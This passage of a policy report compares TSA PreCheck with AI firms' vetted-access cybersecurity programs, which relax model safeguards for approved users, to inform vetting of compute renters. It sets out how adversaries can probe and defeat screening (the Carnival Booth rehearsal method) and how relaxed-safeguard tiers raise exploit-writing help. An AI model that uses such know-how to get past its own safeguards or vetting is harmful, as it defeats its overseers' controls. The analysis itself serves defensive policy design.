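The argument applies less well to compute because most people who rent chips are neither attacking nor defending anything, whereas a hospital's security team can fix a flaw that an attacker would have used. The argument might justify fast approval for a few renters, such as a researcher training a model to detect new pathogens. Fast approval for everyone else needs a different justification, such as saving time for customers who pose little risk.

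### Applying for Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, along with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. A request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" can come from the software's owner or from someone planning a break-in, and OpenAI's automated monitors could interrupt both. OpenAI therefore offered to relax some safeguards for people it had identified. The program is now called Daybreak.

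Individual applicants must be at least 18. OpenAI also requires them to have a paid plan, turn on a setting called Advanced Account Security and register a physical security key. They can't start the identity check until they have done all this, so they may have to buy a key before they learn whether they qualify.

The contractor Persona then checks the applicant's government ID. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the process also includes know-your-customer checks and "trust signals" such as the health of the applicant's device. The only disqualifying fact OpenAI publishes is being under 18.

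OpenAI makes the final decision after considering the person's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem." TSA has no equivalent of that last criterion, since it doesn't ask whether a passenger's trip will benefit aviation. The criterion is also hard to reconcile with *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), in which OpenAI promised in April to use "clear, objective criteria" and avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets access. A well-intentioned beginner may lack the record of helping others that a well-known researcher can easily show.

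Approved users may work only on systems that they own or have permission to test, and they may not resell their access. The usual safeguards apply unless the user turns on the relaxed ones for a request. A compute scheme could likewise apply ordinary limits to every job unless the developer chooses to use the larger allowance. That would prevent some accidents, including some caused by AI agents, but a thief who controlled the account could also turn on the allowance.

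### What individuals get from approval

OpenAI divided the program into two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on general-purpose models for defensive work, such as analyzing malware. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained for security research, including writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw).

The difference between the tiers is large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how often the company's models would carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system. Its general model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 percent of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0 percent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0 percent. Blue access therefore does very little for people who want the most dangerous help, though the test probably understates how much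 Blue helps with everyday defense, because OpenAI designed it around the kind of work Red is for.

In August OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals. By late November individuals could apply only for Blue, although a few had access to Red as an exception.

Blue has also become less useful as OpenAI has released new models. It reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Red. An independent researcher who has passed every check therefore faces the same safeguards as an unvetted user on OpenAI's newest models.

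### Hardware keys and lost approvals

In *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), published on April 30, OpenAI told individual members who used its most permissive models to turn on the Advanced Account Security setting from June 1. The setting disables passwords and account recovery by email or text message. In August, OpenAI announced that every individual member would need a hardware key from September 1. Its later instructions gave existing users until October 1 to comply.

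A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. OpenAI confirms the hardware key's model by checking information the key has signed. In April, OpenAI let organizations instead attest that their own login systems resisted phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into giving up a password.

Members who don't comply go back to standard access but keep their ChatGPT accounts and old chats. Those who lose access over their security settings can't restore it just by plugging in a security key. They must also verify their identity again and pass another review. A new identity check is reasonable, because somebody else could have taken over the account while it was less secure. Reconsidering whether the person deserves access is harder to justify when only the account settings have changed.

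A more serious problem appeared in August. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported losing access after more than a month, with no email or warning. Support blamed a technical issue and told the user to reapply. The new application failed, and support said it could not restore the earlier approval or change the new result. Two other users described similar problems.

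OpenAI has confirmed the main facts, saying that it corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It apologized for the error and invited those users to reapply under current rules, with no guarantee of approval. Its statement doesn't make clear whether the fault had let in people who should have failed. If it had, the second refusal may have been correct, but the user had no way to find out. Support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

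It is unclear how common such cases are. In April OpenAI said it was expanding the program to "thousands" of individuals and hundreds of teams. It does not appear to have published how many people it has approved, refused or removed since then, or how many have successfully reapplied, so outsiders can't estimate how many of its refusals are mistakes, though they can for PreCheck.

### Comparable programs at Anthropic and Google

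The nearest equivalent is Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since October. The lowest tier, Defense Access, accepts applications from independent researchers, people who maintain free software, and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. It covers work such as analyzing malware and confirming suspected flaws. Only organizations can apply for the two higher tiers, which allow penetration testing and exploit development.

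An individual shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes their security work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Applicants it refuses can reapply after seven days, and it advises them to bring stronger evidence. Like OpenAI, it does not appear to publish how many people it approves or refuses.

Anthropic includes its newest Mythos models in every tier, so approved individuals get something from them that unapproved users don't. In return, Anthropic normally keeps records of what they do with the models to look for misuse. It also requires access keys to expire within seven days, and on December 15 it will stop allowing the keys in this tier. Short-lived keys would suit compute accounts too, because a thief who copied one could use it for only a few days.

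Google vets only organizations. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives early access to its security models to groups such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. Google checks each organization's security history and ethical record, and the organization must track which employees use the models. The program had more than 650 partners when it launched in September (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). A researcher without an employer cannot join, but any Google Cloud customer can use Google's code-repair tool with its public models.

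Amazon, Microsoft and Google don't appear to run a public program like these for individuals who want to rent large numbers of chips. Their commercial limits on new accounts come closest.

### Persona's role and the exposed code

Persona also handles identity checks for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Persona collects and holds the ID images and selfies, and Anthropic decides how long to keep them. Anthropic can view them on Persona's system, for instance to review an appeal, but doesn't store copies. Anthropic says that neither company may use them for marketing and that it doesn't train models on them. TechRadar reported that some users were still worried about their data when the checks began in April 2026.

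Persona had attracted criticism two months earlier. Security researchers found that anyone could open nearly 2,500 of its files on a server authorized for US government use, Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune. The files contained front-end code, which runs in a visitor's browser, and showed that Persona compared faces with watchlists and screened people against lists of "politically exposed persons," such as senior officials. Banks run similar checks, but the discovery alarmed users of Discord, a chat service that had used Persona to check ages.

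Fortune and Malwarebytes describe exposed Persona code, which is much less serious than a leak of passports or selfies. Kotaku, by contrast, wrote that the researchers had found it surprisingly easy to reach data gathered by Persona. The code is no longer online, according to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*.

Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, replied to the researchers by email and later published the correspondence. He complained that a statement he had made without that context had "only created more conspiracy theories." One of the researchers, vmfunc, credited Persona with fixing the exposed files quickly but objected that Song had ignored 18 questions in his first reply.

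Relying on the same contractor is risky for OpenAI and Anthropic, even if no personal data leaked this time. A serious breach at Persona could expose security researchers who use either company's models, and foreign intelligence services would want a list of them. Applicants who want access to both companies' models still have to prove their identity twice and wait for two separate decisions, so they don't get the main benefit of a shared contractor.

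### How the company programs compare with PreCheck

| | PreCheck | OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | TSA | The company that sells the model |
| Available records | Criminal, immigration and intelligence records, searched partly by fingerprint | ID, sometimes a selfie or device signals, and what the applicant says about their work |
| Where approval works | Participating airlines and airports | One company's models, including through some cloud providers |
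| What a refused person can do | Ask TSA to correct the record within 60 days | Retry or reapply where the company allows it |
| What the decision-maker sees afterward | New criminal records and other government alerts | Usually, what the person asks the model to do |

#### Who decides

The companies earn money from the people they approve, which gives them a reason to be lenient. OpenAI says buying a contract doesn't guarantee access, and either company would suffer if an approved user caused a disaster. These restraints are useful, but outsiders can't tell how well they work without seeing whom the companies refuse.

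The government also has some influence over who gets access. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI limited the model to customers the administration had approved during a cybersecurity review, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Anthropic reviews every application for its highest tier with the US government. Government involvement can provide better information for vetting, but PreCheck also has published criteria and a written procedure for corrections. If officials choose customers informally, applicants are subject to the government's power without those protections.

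#### What they can check

An AI company can't search the FBI's files by fingerprint, so a convicted hacker whose passport looks fine might pass. But it can judge an applicant's work better than TSA could. Anthropic tells applicants to send evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry listing or a bug bounty profile, and warns that a LinkedIn page usually isn't enough.

#### Whether approval carries over

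Anthropic and OpenAI don't accept each other's approvals. Anthropic's approval in one organization doesn't carry over to a person's other organizations, but it can extend to accounts at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Customers run a command in the cloud account to prove they control it, and Anthropic can then turn on their tier there. OpenAI also requires its own approval before someone can use Daybreak through Amazon's Bedrock service.

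Cloud companies already let AI companies decide which cloud customers may use a restricted model, which is a useful precedent for compute. A government agency could similarly tell cloud companies which accounts may rent more chips. Cloud companies cooperate now because they want to sell the models, so the government might have to require them to honor its decisions about chips.

#### What appeal exists

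Anthropic offers a help form to people who run out of attempts at the identity check and an appeal form to people whose accounts it has banned. It may narrow or withdraw program access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. CBP claims the same kind of discretion over Global Entry, but it has an ombudsman, and a traveler can argue in court that the agency violated the Constitution. Constitutional due process requirements generally don't apply to a private company acting on its own.

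Rejected users have no independent appeal. This is tolerable while they can keep using the ordinary model and apply to a competitor, but it would be much less tolerable if every compute provider had to enforce the same rejection.

#### What they see after approval

The companies can start with a fairly light check because they can usually monitor what users do afterward. If an approved user asks for help breaking into a bank, the request is evidence, and the company can cut off access the same day. TSA, by contrast, sees a member's new arrests but very little of what the member is planning.

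OpenAI's program depends on information about who is asking and why. In April, the company warned that it might restrict its most permissive models for customers who don't let it keep their data and for those who reach the models through another company's platform, since it has less of that information in both cases.

A compute provider normally can't read a customer's code or data. If it copied the AI companies' quick identity check, it would lack the monitoring that makes that check reasonable. It could instead examine applicants more thoroughly, or offer a larger compute allowance to developers who agree to some monitoring of their jobs, much as Anthropic makes data retention a condition of access. Many companies would refuse to let a cloud provider look at an unreleased model, but an independent researcher who plans to publish the results anyway might accept.

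## Testing whether pre-vetting lowers risk

PreCheck's time savings are easy to measure, but its effect on safety is much harder to determine. Terrorists attack US airliners so rarely that a year without an attack doesn't show whether the program helped, did harm or made no difference.

The best available substitute is the chance that screeners would stop an attacker who did turn up. With a fast lane and an ordinary lane, that chance is

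(share of attackers with approval × detection rate in the fast lane) + (share without approval × detection rate in the ordinary lane)

Suppose officers used to catch 50 percent of attackers. After the program starts, they catch 40 percent in the fast lane and, because they have more time, 55 percent in the ordinary lane. If one attacker in ten is approved for the fast lane, the overall rate rises to 53.5 percent. If half are approved, it falls to 47.5 percent. An evaluator therefore needs to know what share of attackers can get approval, what share of them the fast lane misses, and how much better the ordinary lane has become, none of which can be inferred from shorter lines.

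### The Carnival Booth argument

*Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002), a paper written for an MIT course, argued that attackers can find out which people get lighter screening and then use those people in an attack. The paper was about CAPS, a system that predated PreCheck. CAPS gave each passenger a secret risk score based on ticket purchases and selected the highest scorers for extra searches.

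The attack has four steps:

1. A terrorist group sends a member on an ordinary flight without a weapon.
2. The member notes whether officers single them out, which is obvious to anyone whose bags they unpack.
3. If officers do, the group tries someone else. If they don't, the same member flies again to make sure.
4. Once a member has passed several times, the group sends that person with a bomb.

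Chakrabarti and Strauss compared CAPS with purely random selection, assuming an airport could search 8 percent of passengers closely. A close search caught 75 percent of attackers and the basic check caught 25 percent. Under random selection, an attacker's chance of being caught was

0.08 × 75% + 0.92 × 25% = 29%

Under CAPS, the airport used three-quarters of its close searches on high scorers and chose only 2 percent of passengers at random. An attacker who knew that his score was low faced only the random searches:

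0.02 × 75% + 0.98 × 25% = 26%

The profile had therefore made the airport slightly less safe. In a simulation with 7,000 attacks for each setting, CAPS did worse than random selection once the group required four clean rehearsals, and after six the scores were useless. This was true even when the profile was good at telling terrorists from other passengers, because the group needed the profile to miss only one member.

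The detection rates were arbitrary, and the real distribution of scores was secret, so the size of the gap means little. The argument also holds only if the group has enough members, time and money to keep trying, its members' scores stay the same between the rehearsals and the attack, and they can rehearse safely. According to the paper, the last assumption is reasonable because police have no grounds to arrest an unarmed passenger who isn't wanted for anything. The paper cites press reports that the September 11 hijackers had rehearsed on the flights they later took.

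### Replies and how they apply to PreCheck

In *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* (2006), Martonosi and Barnett doubted that terrorist groups have an unlimited supply of members whom the screening system rates independently. If intelligence agencies know that two people are connected and flag one, they are more likely to flag the other.

They also showed that a rehearsal can discourage an attack. In their example, a lone terrorist has a 60 percent chance of being rated high risk. His attack would succeed 15 percent of the time if he were rated high risk and 80 percent of the time if he were rated low risk. He attacks only if his chance of success is at least 25 percent. Without a rehearsal, he estimates his chance at 41 percent and goes ahead. With one, he gives up if officers flag him, so the overall chance of a successful attack falls to 0.4 × 80 percent, or 32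 percent.

This result is fragile. If the terrorist has one accomplice whom the system rates independently, the chance that at least one of them gets a low rating is 64 percent. The chance of a successful attack after rehearsals is then 51 percent, higher than without rehearsals. The reply is strongest against individuals and very small groups.

PreCheck makes probing easier in one way, because TSA tells applicants whether they passed and approval can last five years. But each attempt costs about $80 and gives the government a set of fingerprints. The risk rules that once gave PreCheck to people who had never enrolled were easier to probe, because a traveler could book a flight and check the boarding pass for the PreCheck mark without applying.

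TSA's random checks on members limit what an attacker gains from approval, but the effect depends on the share of members TSA picks. At the detection rates in *Carnival Booth*, an attacker who is a member has a 26 percent chance of being caught if TSA picks 2 percent of members, and a 29 percent chance if it picks 8 percent. TSA doesn't appear to publish the share it picks.

Recurrent vetting weakens the assumption that a person's status stays the same. A recruit who is arrested after approval may lose membership before the attack. But the FBI has nothing new to report about a recruit who stays out of trouble, so a patient group could wait and then attack using a recruit who is still approved.

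In *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program* (2011), Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette of RAND, a policy research organization, modeled a program that terrorists try to join. They found that security could improve even if some attackers were approved. According to RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012), this depends on high participation and on redirecting the saved effort to everyone else. The 2011 result was theoretical, as ASIS International's *RAND* (2011) pointed out, because PreCheck hadn't started yet.

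### Stewart and Mueller's estimate for PreCheck

The most detailed public assessment of the program itself comes from Mark Stewart, an engineer, and John Mueller, a political scientist. Stewart and Mueller (2018), in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, treat aviation security as 18 layers, including police work, the checkpoint, resistance by passengers and the chance that the bomb fails. An attacker has to get past all of them, so

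chance of success = (1 − disruption rate of layer 1) × (1 − disruption rate of layer 2) × … × (1 − disruption rate of layer 18)

There was little data on how often each security layer works, so the model uses verbal judgments converted to numbers. "Probably not," for instance, became 25 percent. In the model, a terrorist organization that isn't deterred has a 6.9 percent chance of bringing down an airliner.

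For PreCheck, they assumed that half of passengers use it and that it raises the checkpoint's disruption rate from 25 to 30 percent. Without that increase, the attacker's chance would be

6.9% × (0.75 ÷ 0.70) ≈ 7.4%

PreCheck therefore reduces the risk by half a percentage point. This reduction follows directly from the assumption about the checkpoint, so it is not independent evidence that the checkpoint got better.

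That assumption combines two effects. Stewart and Mueller estimate that PreCheck makes screening nearly 40 percent less effective for passengers rated low risk and close to 30 percent more effective for those rated high risk. Applied to the original 25 percent, this gives detection rates of about 15 and 32.5 percent. If *a* is the share of attackers who get into the fast lane, PreCheck breaks even when

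15a + 32.5 × (1 − a) = 25

or when *a* is about 43 percent. An overall rate of 30 percent implies that only about one attacker in seven gets in.

The benefit also disappears if screening in the ordinary lane doesn't improve, because every attacker who gets approved then makes the system worse. The paper reports that PreCheck allowed TSA to cut more than 1,500 screeners, from a workforce of about 30,000, and save $110 million in fiscal year 2016. TSA might still have examined other passengers more closely, but it can't have spent all of the saved effort on them.

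Even on the paper's assumptions, most of the benefit is passenger convenience. The paper assumes a 15 percent chance each year of an attempt that security measures fail to deter, and a loss of $25 billion if the attack succeeds. Reducing the chance of success by half a percentage point is then worth about $19 million a year. The savings on screeners are almost six times as much, and the paper values the better passenger experience at up to $3 billion.

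An earlier version of the research also counted attacks that security deters, which left less risk for PreCheck to reduce. *Security Analysis of TSA PreCheck* (Schneier, 2016) reproduces its summary, which gives an extra risk reduction of 0.056 percent for terrorist organizations and 0.021 percent for lone attackers. Under most realistic assumptions PreCheck lowered risk, perhaps by as much as 1 percent, and under the worst assumptions it raised it by about 0.1 percent. Together the two studies make a reasonable case that PreCheck does little harm, but they are weak evidence that it makes flying safer.

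*What airline passengers want most* (Chaffee, 2017) describes another modeling study, which found that expanding programs like PreCheck would bring the most overall value to society. A principal architect of TSA's screening system co-wrote the study.

### What auditors found in the PreCheck lanes

According to DHS OIG's *Security Enhancements Needed to the TSA Pre✓ Initiative* (2015), Congress told TSA to make 25 percent of passengers eligible for expedited screening by the end of 2013 and to plan for 50 percent a year later. TSA couldn't enroll people in PreCheck that fast, so it filled the PreCheck lanes partly with passengers chosen by its risk rules and partly with people from the ordinary line, a practice called "managed inclusion."

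In June 2015, Inspector General Roth told the Senate that lighter screening was sound for enrolled members and people vetted by other agencies (*Oversight of the Transportation Security Administration*, Roth 2015). But he said the risk rules and managed inclusion "create security vulnerabilities" because TSA was giving lighter screening to people it hadn't properly assessed. TSA rejected most of his office's 17 recommendations.

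GAO had also found that TSA had not tested how well managed inclusion worked as a whole. Some of the officers who chose passengers for it were trained to spot suspicious behavior. GAO reviewed more than 400 studies and found that people do this no better than chance, or only slightly better. Stewart and Mueller report that in September 2015 TSA stopped using these officers to send people to PreCheck lanes.

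An earlier study found that managed inclusion made little difference to risk, which makes sense because an attacker couldn't count on being chosen. The reasoning in *Carnival Booth* implies that random leniency is safer than leniency an attacker can predict. The risk rules were the more serious weakness, and Congress was right to restrict the lanes later.

TSA measured its success by the number of travelers on its lists of low-risk people, which doesn't show whether those travelers are low risk. It adopted a goal of 25 million after GAO asked it to align its goals with its measures, and GAO accepted that goal.

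Covert tests could show what screeners in PreCheck lanes miss. The inspector general's investigators regularly try to carry fake weapons and explosives through checkpoints, but the government classifies the results. A source told ABC News that screeners failed around 80 percent of the time in one round, according to International Airport Review's *Disturbing TSA failures*. That figure is unofficial and covers checkpoints in general, and there seems to be no public one for PreCheck lanes.

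CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes the latest case, a November 2025 audit that raised concerns about letting all passengers keep their shoes on. The Department of Homeland Security restricted a key finding to 13 people, who did not include the TSA leaders who needed to act on it. In March 2026 the inspector general was still waiting for TSA's formal response. *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing ‘very concerning’* (Price, 2026) reports that the new homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told a House hearing in November that the policy had never put travelers at risk. If scanners do miss things hidden in shoes, PreCheck lanes had the same weakness for years before 2025.

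The public therefore doesn't know the detection rate in either lane, how often TSA picks members at random, or whether any attacker has ever applied. Officials with clearances may know the first two.

### The arithmetic of rare offenders

How many attackers get approved depends on the background check, and a check can be very accurate for ordinary people while missing most of the dangerous ones. Suppose 100,000 people apply and 20 of them intend harm. The check catches a quarter of the 20 and wrongly flags 0.07 percent of everyone else. That rate borrows TSA's figure for all initial refusals, many of which are correct, so it is only a placeholder. The results are

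20 × 25% = 5 harmful people flagged

99,980 × 0.07% ≈ 70 harmless people flagged

20 − 5 = 15 harmful people approved

The agency makes the right decision for 99.9 percent of applicants. Yet 14 of every 15 people it flags are harmless, and it approves three-quarters of the harmful applicants. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Harmful people flagged | Harmless people flagged | Harmful people approved |
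|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 70 | 15 |
| Check catches 50% of harmful applicants | 10 | 70 | 10 |
| Check catches 75% | 15 | 70 | 5 |
| False flags fall by half, to 0.035% | 5 | 35 | 15 |
| False flags rise to 2.4%, CBP's overall refusal rate | 5 | 2,400 | 15 |
| 2 applicants intend harm | 0.5 | 70 | 1.5 |
| 200 applicants intend harm | 50 | 70 | 150 |

The number of harmful applicants matters most, because nobody knows it to within a factor of ten and the number of them approved rises in proportion to it. Among the things an agency can control, the share of harmful applicants it catches matters most for security. The false-flag rate matters greatly to the people wrongly refused, but it doesn't affect how many harmful people the agency approves, so an agency that refuses more applicants doesn't necessarily catch a larger share of the harmful ones.

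Vetting is weaker against groups, because they can send several recruits and need only one to pass. If each recruit has a 75 percent chance of passing, a group that sends two has a 94 percent chance of getting at least one approved. Even if the check caught 90 percent of harmful applicants, a group that sent ten would get at least one approved about 65 percent of the time. These figures assume that the agency judges each recruit separately. It could do better by looking for applicants who share an address, a payment card or a suspiciously similar project description.

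### What could replace the airport scanner

An attacker approved as a trusted traveler still has to get a weapon past an X-ray machine and a metal detector, which work without any information about the passenger's intentions. A compute scheme would need an equivalent check for harmful users it approved by mistake.

Usage limits are the closest match because they apply to the job, regardless of who submits it. If a developer's allowance is 10^23 operations, a provider can stop a run when it reaches that total without judging whether the run is dangerous. But the limit doesn't prevent harmful work that needs fewer operations.

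Workload records can reveal that a user resold compute or ran an unexpectedly large job. But a dangerous training run may look exactly like a harmless one in these records, unlike a bomb on an X-ray. Safeguards built into a model, such as refusals and request monitoring, come closer to examining what the user is doing, but they offer little protection when someone runs a downloaded model on rented chips.

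The next table shows what happens to the 20 harmful applicants if these later checks together catch 40 percent of misuse normally and 25 percent in a lighter version. Both percentages are invented. The last column is an average.

| Arrangement | Harmful users nobody catches |
|---|---|
| No pre-vetting, and everyone gets the normal checks | 12 |
| Refused people can't rent, and approved people get the normal checks | 9 |
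| Refused people can't rent, and approved people get lighter checks | 11.25 |
| Refused people can't rent, and approved people get no further checks | 15 |
| Refused people can rent with normal checks, and approved people get lighter ones | 14.25 |

Pre-vetting helps when it is added to the normal checks. If approval replaces them, more harmful users escape than with no vetting. The arrangement in the last row, which is most like PreCheck, also does worse than no vetting. To bring the number who escape back down to 12, providers would have to catch 85 percent of the harmful people whom the agency had refused.

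Martonosi and Barnett reached a similar conclusion about airports. In their model, the chance of stopping an attacker is roughly

basic detection rate + share of attackers flagged × extra detection from a closer search

Raising the basic search's detection rate by ten percentage points raises the overall detection rate by ten points, because everyone goes through that search. In the example, flagging another ten percentage points of attackers for the closer search raises the overall rate by only 6.5 points. If the closer search finds no more than the basic one, sorting people doesn't improve detection.

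This is a serious problem for compute, where providers have few checks of either kind. A government would probably gain more at first by improving usage limits and workload records for everyone than by deciding who may skip them. Approved developers could safely skip the paperwork at each purchase, such as showing a passport or explaining the project again.

Random reviews would help too. If an officer closely examined the jobs of a random 5 percent of approved developers each month, a developer who misused compute all year would have a 46 percent chance of being reviewed at least once. A developer who needed only a month would have a 5 percent chance, so the reviews should include more of the largest jobs.

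### Measures for a pilot

A pilot with 10,000 developers could measure several things that TSA has never published data on. Before enrolling anyone, the government should decide what to measure and which results would end the pilot. It should not set an enrollment target, given what happened when TSA was under pressure to fill PreCheck lanes.

To test for identity fraud, an outside auditor would send in applicants with forged documents or borrowed identities, without telling the staff who handled them. According to GAO, TSA found problems with its own covert testing in 2015, which is a good reason not to let the agency test itself. If 20 of 200 testers were approved, the true approval rate would probably be between 6 and 15 percent. Other testers should use their real names but give false project descriptions, since a harmful applicant may lie only about the project. The auditor should publish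 the overall rates and keep the methods secret.

An independent panel would recheck every refusal to find the wrongful ones, including refusals that nobody appealed, which TSA's figures on mistakes leave out. At CBP's rate, there would be about 240 refusals.

To measure the time saved by pre-vetting, the agency would randomly assign half of the approved developers to a faster purchasing process and keep the other half in the ordinary one. It would compare how long each group waited from order to access, then subtract the time spent applying and renewing from any time saved. Providers would also record whether their staff used the hours they saved to examine unfamiliar customers.

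Providers will find more misuse wherever they look harder, so auditors should review random samples of approved and unapproved users in exactly the same way. Even then, a difference in misuse wouldn't prove that vetting caused it, because people who volunteer for a background check may be more careful to begin with. Comparing the two randomly assigned halves gives better evidence on whether the faster process itself leads to more misuse.

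Auditors would have to count fairly common violations, such as reselling access, lending an account or running a project other than the one approved. With 2,500 people in each group, they could probably tell a 1 percent violation rate from a 2 percent rate. Catastrophic misuse is too rare to measure this way. If none of 10,000 approved developers did anything disastrous in a year, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, by a standard statistical rule. The starting case above assumed that 2 in 10,000 applicants intended harm, so a pilot with no disasters could still have approved all of them.
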